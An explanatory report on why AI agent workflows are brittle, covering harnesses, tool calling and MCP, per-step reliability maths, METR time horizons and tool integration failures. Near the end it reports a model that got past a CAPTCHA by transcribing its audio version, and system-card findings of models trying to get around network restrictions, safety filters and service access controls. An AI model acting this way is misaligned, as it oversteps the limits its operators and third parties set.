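# Why AI agent workflows remain brittle: harnesses, tool integration and the gap between model capability and finished work

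## What is an agent workflow, and what does the software around the model do?

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it act on other software. By itself, a language model only produces text. It can write that an order came to €960, but it can't open the orders database to check. The program around it gives the model a list of available tools, carries out the actions the model requests, returns the results, and eventually stops. Engineers call this program a harness, or sometimes a scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and harness together.

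An agent workflow is a job that one or more agents carry out across several tools, from the request to the delivered result. Coding workflows are the most developed. Their harnesses include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, the open platform OpenHands, and SWE-agent, an early research harness with a stripped-down successor called mini-SWE-agent. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so the choice of harness matters.

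### An invoice, step by step

Suppose a clerk types a request to check invoice 4471 against its purchase order, update the record, and write to the supplier if something is wrong. Before the model reads the request, the harness adds a system prompt and a set of tool definitions. The system prompt contains standing instructions, such as which discrepancies matter and how the company addresses its suppliers. The tool definitions cover `read_invoice`, `find_order`, `update_record` and `send_email`. Each is a short structured text that gives the tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments it takes. Bolin (2026) prints some real definitions in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The main Codex tool, which runs commands on the user's computer, takes the command, a working directory and a time limit.

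The model then produces text. If that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, the harness executes it. The invoice task takes five of these rounds.

| Round | The model writes | The harness executes | Text that comes back | What the model sees next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_invoice(id="4471")` | Fetches the file and extracts its text | "Harrow Paper. Order 883. 50 boxes at €24. Total €1,200." | Instructions, tool definitions, request, its own call, the invoice text |
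| 2 | `find_order(number="883")` | Queries the purchasing database | "Order 883: 40 boxes at €24. Total €960. Delivered: 40." | All of that, plus the second call and the order |
| 3 | `update_record(id="4471", status="disputed", note="Billed 50, ordered 40")` | Confirms that the agent may edit invoices, then writes to the accounting system | "Saved. Status: disputed." | All of that, plus the third call and the confirmation |
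| 4 | `send_email(to="Harrow Paper", body="…")` | Holds the message until the clerk approves it, then passes it to the mail server | "Accepted for delivery." | All of that, plus the email and the server's reply |
| 5 | A message to the clerk: ten boxes too many, record marked disputed, supplier informed | Finds no tool call in the text, displays the message and stops | Nothing | Nothing, until the clerk writes again |

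The model reaches the database only through the harness. In round 2 the model outputs text, which the harness reads to find the matching function. The harness then runs that function and adds the result to the next prompt. In a real example from Bolin, the model requests `cat README.md`, a command that prints a file. Codex runs the command and appends the file's contents, labelled with the same identifier as the call, so the next prompt contains both the request and its result.

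The last column of the table causes trouble later because, in a harness like Codex, the model rereads the whole record every round, and the record only grows. Bolin concedes that the total data sent over a conversation therefore grows quadratically. With caching, the provider can reuse earlier computation if the new prompt begins with exactly the old one, so the cost of running the model grows only roughly in line with the length of the conversation. Changing the tools partway through means the prompts no longer match in this way. The context window also sets a hard limit on how much text, counted in tokens (words or word fragments), a model can handle in one call, including its own reply. Five rounds stay far below that limit, but an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in answer to a single request.

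The loop ended in round 5 because the model produced a message without a tool call, which it can do even when the job isn't done. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory (the full record of a run, which it also calls a transcript) from the outcome. A booking agent's trajectory may end with an announcement that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

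### The parts of a harness

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H the harness. It divides the harness into six components, which handle what the model observes, what enters its context, how the loop advances, how actions run, what the system stores, and how it verifies and constrains the work. Other surveys from 2026 divide the harness differently, and *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that no universally accepted definition exists. The disagreement is mostly about where one component ends and the next begins, and an engineer building the invoice agent would have to settle the same practical matters under any of these schemes.

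The system prompt and the tool definitions come first, since they are the model's only information about its surroundings. Small choices in them have large effects. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reports that the company's coding agent kept making mistakes with relative file paths, which depend on the current folder, after it had moved out of the starting folder. The mistakes stopped when the engineers changed the tool to require full paths. The article also says they spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt.

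Context handling determines what stays in the model's context window as the record grows. Codex uses a method called compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. Users of early versions had to type a command to do this, but the harness now does it automatically once the conversation passes a set number of tokens. Memory is whatever the harness keeps outside the context window, such as saved files, plans, checkpoints or notes from earlier runs. The model can use this material only after the harness or a tool call brings it back into the prompt.

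Permissions set what the agent may do and when a person must agree first. The clerk's approval in round 4 follows OpenAI's 2023 advice to developers to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world impact, such as sending email. Limits on one tool may not apply to others. Codex runs its own command tool in a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, but the sandbox does not cover tools from outside suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits.

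The harness also sets the rules for retries, timeouts and when to stop a run. Li and colleagues read their trajectories and found that these rules affected the outcome of some runs. PI, a deliberately lean harness, sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs got stuck on a final command that never returned. OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failures. This rule cut off 55 runs, 48 of them because the model Kimi K3 kept submitting a file edit without the text to be inserted, and only one of these runs scored above zero. A third harness, openJiuwen, prompts the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. It resumed 100 runs that way, and 48 went on to score above zero, though that figure alone doesn't show how many would have scored anyway. Many harnesses also cap the number of rounds.

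The remaining part is checks, some of which are built into the tools. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents for a simulated shop and a simulated airline, and its code enforces some company rules while leaving others to the agent. The tools return an error if the agent tries a payment method missing from the customer's profile, but not if it miscounts the free baggage allowance, in which case the customer pays the wrong amount. A stronger check is a verifier, which tests whether the finished work is correct without relying on the agent's own opinion. In τ-bench the verifier compares the final database with the only correct one and looks for required facts in the agent's replies. Yao and colleagues point out that this can still miss a policy violation, because an agent can reach the correct database without asking for the customer's consent, as the policy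 requires.

### Fixed pipelines and agents

A programmer could handle invoice 4471 without an agent by writing a program whose steps are fixed in advance. The program would read the invoice, extract the order number, fetch the order and compare the two totals. If they differed, it would mark the record as disputed and call a language model once, to draft the email.

Anthropic's main distinction is between systems in which predefined code paths direct the model and its tools, and systems in which the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools. Anthropic uses "workflow" only for the first kind. Since the word ordinarily means a whole job, "pipeline" is a safer name for that kind.

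If the invoice carries no order number, a pipeline stops unless the programmer wrote a branch for that case. An agent can search by supplier and date, find two candidate orders, and ask the clerk which is correct, but it can also pick the wrong one and carry on. Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works, with pipelines for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones whose number of steps can't be predicted. It warns that agents cost more and can compound their errors. Pipelines can also handle less routine work. Li and colleagues cite Agentless, which reached competitive results on software repair with a fixed sequence of steps and no autonomous loop. For matching invoices, where the steps are known, a pipeline looks like the better default, with an agent for the exceptions.

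In practice, pipelines and agents overlap. An agent that must get approval before sending an email, for example, contains a fixed pipeline step. *AI Agents That Matter* adopts the view, shared by many researchers, that being an agent is a matter of degree.

### Where the loop came from

The pattern of a language model acting, reading the result and acting again goes back to work at Princeton and Google. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave a model three actions on Wikipedia: `search` for a page, `lookup` a string on it, and `finish` with an answer. Their new idea was to let the model write free text as another action. Such a "thought" changes only the context, where it can guide the next step. They taught the format with a few hand-written examples and no retraining.

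On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct got 27.4% of answers exactly right. This was slightly more than acting without thoughts (25.7%) but less than reasoning without tools (29.4%). Combining ReAct with tool-free reasoning raised the score to 35.1%. On two interactive tasks, a text-based household game and a simulated web shop, ReAct beat specially trained systems by 34 and 10 percentage points, respectively. The ReAct paper also reports that the model sometimes repeated the same thought and action and could not get out of the loop, a failure that later harnesses have had to handle.

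Researchers disagree about why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the interleaved thoughts did not produce the gains in tasks such as the household game. Performance depended instead on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, and even trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, hurt it. These findings weaken the original explanation for the gains more than the case for the architecture, because a model still needs some way to act and read the result. Li and colleagues describe most current agents as running this same loop.

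ReAct's harness had to extract actions from ordinary prose. In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced function calling, which removed that need. Developers describe their functions in a standard format, and OpenAI had trained two models to recognise when a request needs a function and to reply with matching arguments in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. In one example, a request to email Anya about coffee becomes a call to `send_email(to, body)`.

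Developers still had to write the code behind each function and rewrite it for each new application. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, from November 2024, introduced an open standard meant to end this duplication. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how tools and data sources are described to agents and how agents call them. The owner of a service, such as an accounting system, runs an MCP server. The harness contains an MCP client, which sends a `tools/list` request to get a list of the server's tools and a `tools/call` request to use one. Any harness with an MCP client can then work with any MCP server.

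The July 2026 version of MCP changed how clients and servers connect. Previously, they opened a session and kept it alive. Now each request is independent and carries its own identification, so any copy of the server can answer it. If a server has to keep track of something between calls, the maintainers advise in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes that it return an explicit handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an argument. They found this worked better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle. They also report close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits, though package downloads are a loose guide to actual use. MCP standardises the connection, but it doesn't ensure that the model calls `find_order` with the right number.

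### Counting success over repeated attempts

Models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Three measures account for this variation, and an agent's scores on them can differ widely.

The simplest measure is pass@1, the average share of tasks solved in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, which indicates what the agent can solve given several tries. In the τ-bench paper, Yao and colleagues added pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the share of tasks solved in all k attempts, which measures consistency. For a task with success probability p on each independent attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. At p = 0.8 and k = 3, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and the chance of three successes is 0.8³, or 51.2%.

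When there are several tasks, the figure is calculated for each one and then averaged. This order matters because two agents with the same pass@1 can differ in consistency.

| Tasks | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, solved 80% of the time | 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| Two tasks, solved 100% and 60% of the time | 80% | 96.8% | 60.8% |

In the second row, the first task always succeeds and the second has a 0.6³, or 21.6%, chance of succeeding three times in a row, so the average is 60.8%. The τ-bench results show the same pattern on a larger scale. GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on the first attempt but only about 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, the figure for eight attempts would have been about 2%, so the model was solving some tasks reliably and others almost never.

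Because p is unknown, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. Cubing c/n overstates pass^3 on average when n is small. Yao and colleagues instead calculate the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. This is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, the estimate is 56/120, or 46.7%.

Which measure to use depends on whether a failed attempt can be discarded. A programmer with a good set of tests can let an agent try to fix a bug three times and keep the version that passes, so pass@3 is a fair measure of the agent's usefulness. The invoice agent's failed attempts can't be discarded, because the supplier already has the email by the time anyone notices the mistake.

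### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a verifier attached. Six of them recur in the evidence on harnesses.

- SWE-bench Verified gives agents real bug reports from popular Python projects, and a repair counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. Anthropic noted in early 2026 that scores had gone from 40% to above 80% in a year.
- SWE-Bench Pro sets longer software tasks, which typically need changes across several files.
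- Terminal-Bench covers whole technical jobs at the command line, such as building the Linux operating system's core from source code. It has gone through several versions of differing difficulty: on 63 tasks from version 4, the best of the 22 pairings that Li and colleagues tried in 2026 solved 38.
- GAIA poses questions for a general assistant that require web searches and reading files, with short answers that are easy to mark.
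- HotpotQA is the Wikipedia question set from the ReAct experiments.
- AppWorld puts the agent in a simulated world of everyday apps, such as email, shopping and payments, and inspects the state of the apps afterwards. Of the six it comes closest to the invoice job.

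## Why does a chain of mostly correct steps so often fail?

The invoice agent can misread a number or call the wrong tool in any of its five rounds, and longer jobs leave more room for such errors. Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps fail independently, and a single failure ruins the job. The whole job then succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 20-step job would succeed about 36% of the time if each step were 95% reliable, and about 82% of the time if each were 99% reliable.

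| Reliability per step | 20 steps succeed | 100 steps succeed | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

The last column is ln 0.5 / ln p, the value of n that solves pⁿ = 0.5. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job that an agent finishes half the time, so Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that benchmarks of short tasks can give a false impression of slowing progress. A rise from 99% to 99.5% per step would barely register on one.

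Suppose an agent gets 95% of steps right and catches and repairs 90% of its errors. The probability that a step leaves an unrepaired error is then 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005. The agent is as reliable as one that gets 99.5% of steps right and never repairs its errors, and it completes a 20-step task about 90% of the time. In general, if the agent gets a step right with probability p and repairs a share r of its errors, the effective reliability of a step is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r).

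The size of r depends on the job as well as the model. If the invoice agent looks up order 838 instead of 883 and no such order exists, the database returns an error and the model can try again. If order 838 does exist, the database returns the wrong order with no sign of a mistake.

### Why the 36% figure misleads

Few real runs meet the assumptions behind multiplying per-step success rates, a popular explanation of why agents fail. The calculation leaves out repair, and it also treats every step as critical when many matter little. A coding agent spends many of its tool calls looking around, and a search in the wrong folder wastes only a little time. If only 10 of the 20 steps can ruin the job, success at 95% per step rises from 36% to 60%.

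Errors also cluster in certain jobs. If an agent never errs on half of its jobs and gets 90% of steps right on the other half, its average is still 95% per step, but 20-step jobs now succeed 56% of the time because the failures all occur in the harder half. So the average accuracy per step doesn't determine how often whole jobs succeed.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from a research organisation that tests AI agents, gives good evidence that an agent's failures cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) studied the METR data across many models. It found that all of an agent's runs at a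 task ended the same way in 83% of cases, against about 60% if the runs had been independent, as reported in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). Rerunning a failed task therefore helps less than the agent's average success rate would suggest.

### A half-life for agents

The number of steps is an awkward measure of a task's length, because one tool call can hold a trivial action or a whole program. METR instead measures a task by the time a human expert needs to complete it. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues at METR tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and fitted a curve of each agent's success rate against human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. The horizons describe the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's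 working time, since an agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that a simple rule fitted the same data about as well as METR's curve. Ord assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a human would take. Its chance of success then falls exponentially with the length of the task. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, an agent completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T₅₀), so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

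The rule also converts one horizon into another. The task length at which the success rate is q equals T₅₀ × ln q / ln 0.5, which is about a third of T₅₀ for 80% success, a seventh for 90%, and a seventieth for 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, where METR estimated 15, and a 99% horizon of about 50 seconds. METR's horizons were doubling every seven months at the time, so Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon had.

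Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He offered it as a rough regularity on one set of tasks, and the human results looked different. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it stayed above 20%. People may be better at repairing their errors, or the human curve may mix stronger and weaker experts, which would flatten it even if every individual failed at a constant rate.

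### What later data did to the half-life

The agents' curves were also flatter than the half-life rule predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) cites METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The rule would have put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes.

Hamilton (2026), whose results Zhao reports, fitted a more flexible formula, exp(−(t/s)^κ). The number s sets the scale and κ sets the shape. A κ of 1 is Ord's constant rate, and a κ below 1 means that success falls off more slowly as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the correction in 2026, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". (The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far.)

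This raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks but shortens the tasks an agent can complete with near-certain success. With κ at 0.9, the 99% length is about 1/110 of the 50% length instead of 1/70, and with κ at 0.6 it is less than a thousandth. Nobody has measured the 99% lengths directly. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

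Zhao proves that the curve can't support the conclusion that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, which is how Ord interprets the data in his 2026 correction. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 hours and the other half 30 minutes. The agent completes 59% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate would then imply 7% at five hours, but the actual figure is 35%, nearly all of it from the easier tasks. When Zhao simulated data with constant rates and tasks of mixed difficulty, the standard fit returned a κ of 0.53. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote in 2025. His formula doesn't describe the curve, but the mechanism behind it could still be right for individual tasks.

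The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Under the half-life rule, an agent that completes 95% of two-minute tasks should complete only 46% of half-hour ones. They found nothing like that drop, presumably because a half-hour task doesn't contain 15 times as many places to fail.

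### The latest time horizons

By 2026, METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure the best agents. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, up from about 5 hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the set contains few very long tasks and some of the figures for how long humans take are guesses. Since May, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do, though the model still occasionally misread subtle instructions.

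METR published its newest update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also state that measuring those capabilities is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and shows continued exponential progress on some capabilities but weaker results on work that calls for judgment.

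The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the estimates to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as individual people differ.

It is less clear whether reliable performance is growing as fast as performance at a 50% success rate. METR reports very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher success rates. A commenter on the LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* noticed the two trends diverging in early 2026. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, the 80% horizon fell from a quarter of the 50% horizon to less than a fifth, which also suggests divergence, but two noisy measurements are too few to confirm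 it.

Time horizons are far shorter for work outside the test set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a projected METR-style 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. Its ratios imply 80% horizons of roughly 12 and 9 minutes for that work. Only part of the gap can come from unreliable execution, because the 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from a general benchmark index and the companies' tasks differ in kind.

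### When the steps affect one another

Two sets of experiments show that a step's difficulty depends on where it occurs in the chain, at least for language models working through long sequences. None of these formulas account for that.

To test execution separately from planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge a long task required. Accuracy still fell as the task went on. Part of the cause was what the paper calls self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make a mistake when its context already contains its own mistakes. Context length alone did not explain the effect, and larger models also showed it. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were less affected, and could also execute much longer tasks in one turn.

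Self-conditioning makes repair less valuable than in the earlier calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's first error doubles its error rate for the rest of the run, even if it repairs that error. The agent that errs on 5% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors would then have a 41% chance of finishing 100 steps, down from 61%. A harness like Codex keeps appending to the model's context, so a failed attempt normally stays there after the repair. Removing failed attempts might help, but it would also remove the evidence of what not to try again.

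Zhao found that the models tested made more mistakes on the same steps when those steps were part of a longer task. The models worked through chains of small sums, each using the previous answer. In the first experiment, each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted both versions of 100 chains eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Three further experiments on new chains gave the same result. The largest gap came from another open model, gpt-oss-20b, which did 31.5 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the chain continued to 96.

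Most of Qwen's difficulty came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. Asking for more answers while keeping the lists the same had little effect. With gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the difficulty. These are small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect won't carry over to an agent with a frontier model. But the results show that the per-step success rate p depends partly on what the harness gives the model, and a benchmark that tests steps one at a time can overstate it.

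### A million steps without an error

If long records and earlier mistakes make steps less reliable, one remedy is to give each step its own short prompt. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) took this to an extreme. It describes a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Even with 99.99% accuracy per move, the chance of getting every move right would be about 1 in 10⁴⁶.

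MAKER assigned each move to a separate agent and sampled several answers for it. In one version of the voting, the first answer to get three votes won. If each sample is independent and right 99.9% of the time, and all wrong answers agree (the worst case), a wrong move wins about one vote in 100 million. That leaves roughly a 1% chance of any error in the whole solution. The experiment largely matched the theory, and the final solution contained no errors. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three rounds, which accounted for nearly all the cost.

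Voting works only if the errors differ from sample to sample. If a model gives the same wrong answer for a certain move 60% of the time, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. Some moves in the experiment took noticeably more rounds than others, which is a warning sign of shared errors. The system also used a filter called red-flagging to discard suspect replies before counting votes.

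The puzzle suits this method unusually well. A known rule generates every move, so the agents don't have to work out a plan. The current position of the disks contains everything the next agent needs and fits in a few lines of text, however long the run has lasted. Each answer is short and exact, so a program can check whether two votes agree. A sample costs only money, because no move takes effect until the vote is over.

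The experiment refutes the claim that small error rates rule out very long runs, but its method depends on a task that someone can cut into small steps with answers that a program can compare. Parts of the invoice job meet these conditions. A vote among three samples could check whether 50 boxes match an order for 40. A vote would not help with the wording of the email, where two good versions may have no sentence in common, and it would not reveal that the purchasing database was out of date.

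### Has reliability kept pace with accuracy?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of reliability in ordinary agent tasks. It defines 12 measures of reliability in four groups, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

| Group | What it measures | How Rabanser and colleagues tested it |
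|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether reruns give the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives changes in conditions | Five rewordings of each task, tool faults injected with a probability of 20%, altered data formats |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Asking the agent to rate its confidence after each task |
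| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results | A language model judging the trajectories |

The overall score averages the first three groups and excludes safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster. The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions and 26 of the original 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors.

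Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed when rerunning a task they had just solved, even with the randomness setting at zero for the models that allow it. They tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

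Most models handled the injected tool faults well, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the request. This is surprising, because a timeout seems like the harder test. One plausible reason is that a tool fault produces an error message the agent can react to, while a misunderstood request does not. This fits the recovery calculation, in which only unnoticed errors do lasting damage.

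Recent models clearly improved on other measures. Their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates, and they broke fewer rules on τ-bench, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. But on GAIA the newer models were no better at identifying which of their own answers were wrong, and some were worse. An agent needs this ability to pass doubtful cases to a person.

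The scoring formula makes the contrast with accuracy look starker. For a task that the agent solves in a share p of its runs, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04, but five failures also score 1. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it three times in five therefore drops from 1 to 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues chose this formula to keep reliability separate from capability, which is reasonable for a user who wants to know what to expect. A user who only wants finished work would prefer pass^k, because it gives no credit for consistent failure.

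The study also used a single harness for each benchmark and notes that others could give different results. Its evidence that consistency lags behind accuracy is convincing for the pairings it tested, but it doesn't show how much of the inconsistency a better harness would remove. How much the remaining inconsistency matters depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, yet unacceptable when it runs unattended.

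## What breaks when an agent is connected to real tools?

The tool faults that Rabanser and colleagues injected did little harm to most models, but real tools can also fail without an error message or return a wrong result that looks normal. Much of the work of connecting an agent to tools is making these failures visible.

MCP removes the need to write custom connection code, but an engineer still has to find out how each call affects the business.

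### What MCP leaves open

One gap is that a tool's definition may specify a field's type but not its meaning. For example, the definition of `find_order` may guarantee that `total` is a number without saying whether it includes tax. If the order total excludes tax and the invoice total includes it, an agent that compares the two will dispute correct invoices. The server's owner can explain the difference in the tool's description, but only in ordinary prose, and only after someone has noticed the problem. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) presents Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and technical jobs that span several applications, which deliberately includes such gaps. In one task, the user asks the agent to update candidates' records from their résumés without specifying a format, so the agent has to infer it from the existing entries.

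An agent connected to real tools can also exceed its authority. A login token identifies the account calling the accounting system, but it doesn't establish whether the agent should mark a particular invoice as disputed. Li and colleagues describe a case in which the harness influenced this kind of decision. GPT-6 Astra, working on a web task about coffee makers, met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. PI and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there, with no credit. openJiuwen twice sent its standard message to continue working, and the model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and finished the task. This was the only run to earn credit, though many companies would have preferred the agent to stop at the CAPTCHA.

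A tool's definition also may not show whether a call is safe to repeat. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 emails a month, 2% of the calls time out, and in half of those cases the message had already gone out. A harness that retries every timeout sends ten suppliers the same complaint twice, while one that never retries leaves the other ten without one. The usual fix is to give each intended email a unique identifier so that the mail service can recognise and ignore repeats, but the service has to support this. MCP has an optional label for tools that are safe to repeat, but the server's owner applies it and the protocol doesn't check that it's correct.

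Undoing a half-finished change is harder still. A database can group several changes so that either all of them happen or none do, but no such grouping covers both an accounting system and a supplier's inbox. If the agent marks invoice 4471 as disputed and the email then fails, the workflow needs a prewritten step to reset the record or alert the clerk. The invoice agent sends the email last because, unlike the record update, it can't be reversed.

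Tool interfaces also change over time. When an owner renames a tool or one of its arguments, an MCP client can fetch the new definition and the model will probably adapt. Ordinary code around the model, such as a permission rule that refers to `update_record` by name, will not. A change of meaning is worse because the definition may stay the same, for example when `total` starts to exclude tax. Harnesses change quickly as well. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a finding that popular coding harnesses ship more than two releases a day. Liu and Han pinned their own experiments to particular versions.

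Toolathlon gives some idea of the labour involved. Li, Zhao and colleagues took most of its tools from existing MCP servers, but many of the open-source ones had bugs or lacked tools that the tasks needed, so they repaired them or wrote their own. Each of the 108 tasks took a graduate student in computer science four to six hours to implement, roughly 430 to 650 hours in all, before several rounds of checking. Much of that time went into creating realistic starting data and scripts to verify the results, so the total overstates the work of connecting the tools, though a company that wants to know whether its agent works also needs test data and checks.

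### How tool calls fail

The table sorts the common failures by mechanism, using the invoice job as an example. The third column matters most because it shows whether the model has anything to react to.

| Failure | In the invoice job | What the model receives | What an engineer can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed arguments | The model calls `update_record` without an invoice number | An error, if the tool checks its input | A message that names the missing argument |
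| Ambiguous description | `search_orders` covers only archived orders, but its description omits this | A normal result from the wrong tool | Descriptions that state when to use each tool |
| Silent timeout | The purchasing database never answers | Nothing | A time limit in the harness |
| Expired credentials | The accounting login lapses overnight | A refusal, or an empty result | Automatic renewal, and an alert to a person |
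| Rate limit | The mail server accepts 100 messages an hour | A refusal, often with a waiting time | Code that waits and tries again |
| Changed schema | `total` starts to exclude tax | A normal result with a new meaning | Daily tests on orders with known answers |
| Mismatched environment | The test system holds only invoices in euros | Nothing unusual until the first invoice in dollars | A test system that matches the live one |

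Tool errors seem to do limited harm when the agent gets a clear error message. Every model that Li, Zhao and colleagues tested sometimes caused errors while a tool was running, for example by passing a wrong parameter. They found no significant correlation between how often a model caused these errors and its overall success rate, and they suggest that the error messages may even help a model learn how a tool works. Calls to tools that don't exist were more likely to lower scores, but leading models made few of them. However, most models succeeded less often in runs that contained a tool error, though some of that difference may be because harder tasks produce more errors.

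An unclear refusal is riskier because the model may misread it. "Access denied" could mean that a login has expired, which the harness can fix by renewing it, or that the agent isn't allowed to access the record. A model that guesses wrong may try to get around the restriction. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that internal monitoring caught occasional attempts to get around network restrictions or safety filters, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions and occurred while the model was trying to finish the user's task. A harness can make such attempts less likely by returning the reason for a refusal and the name of the person who can lift it.

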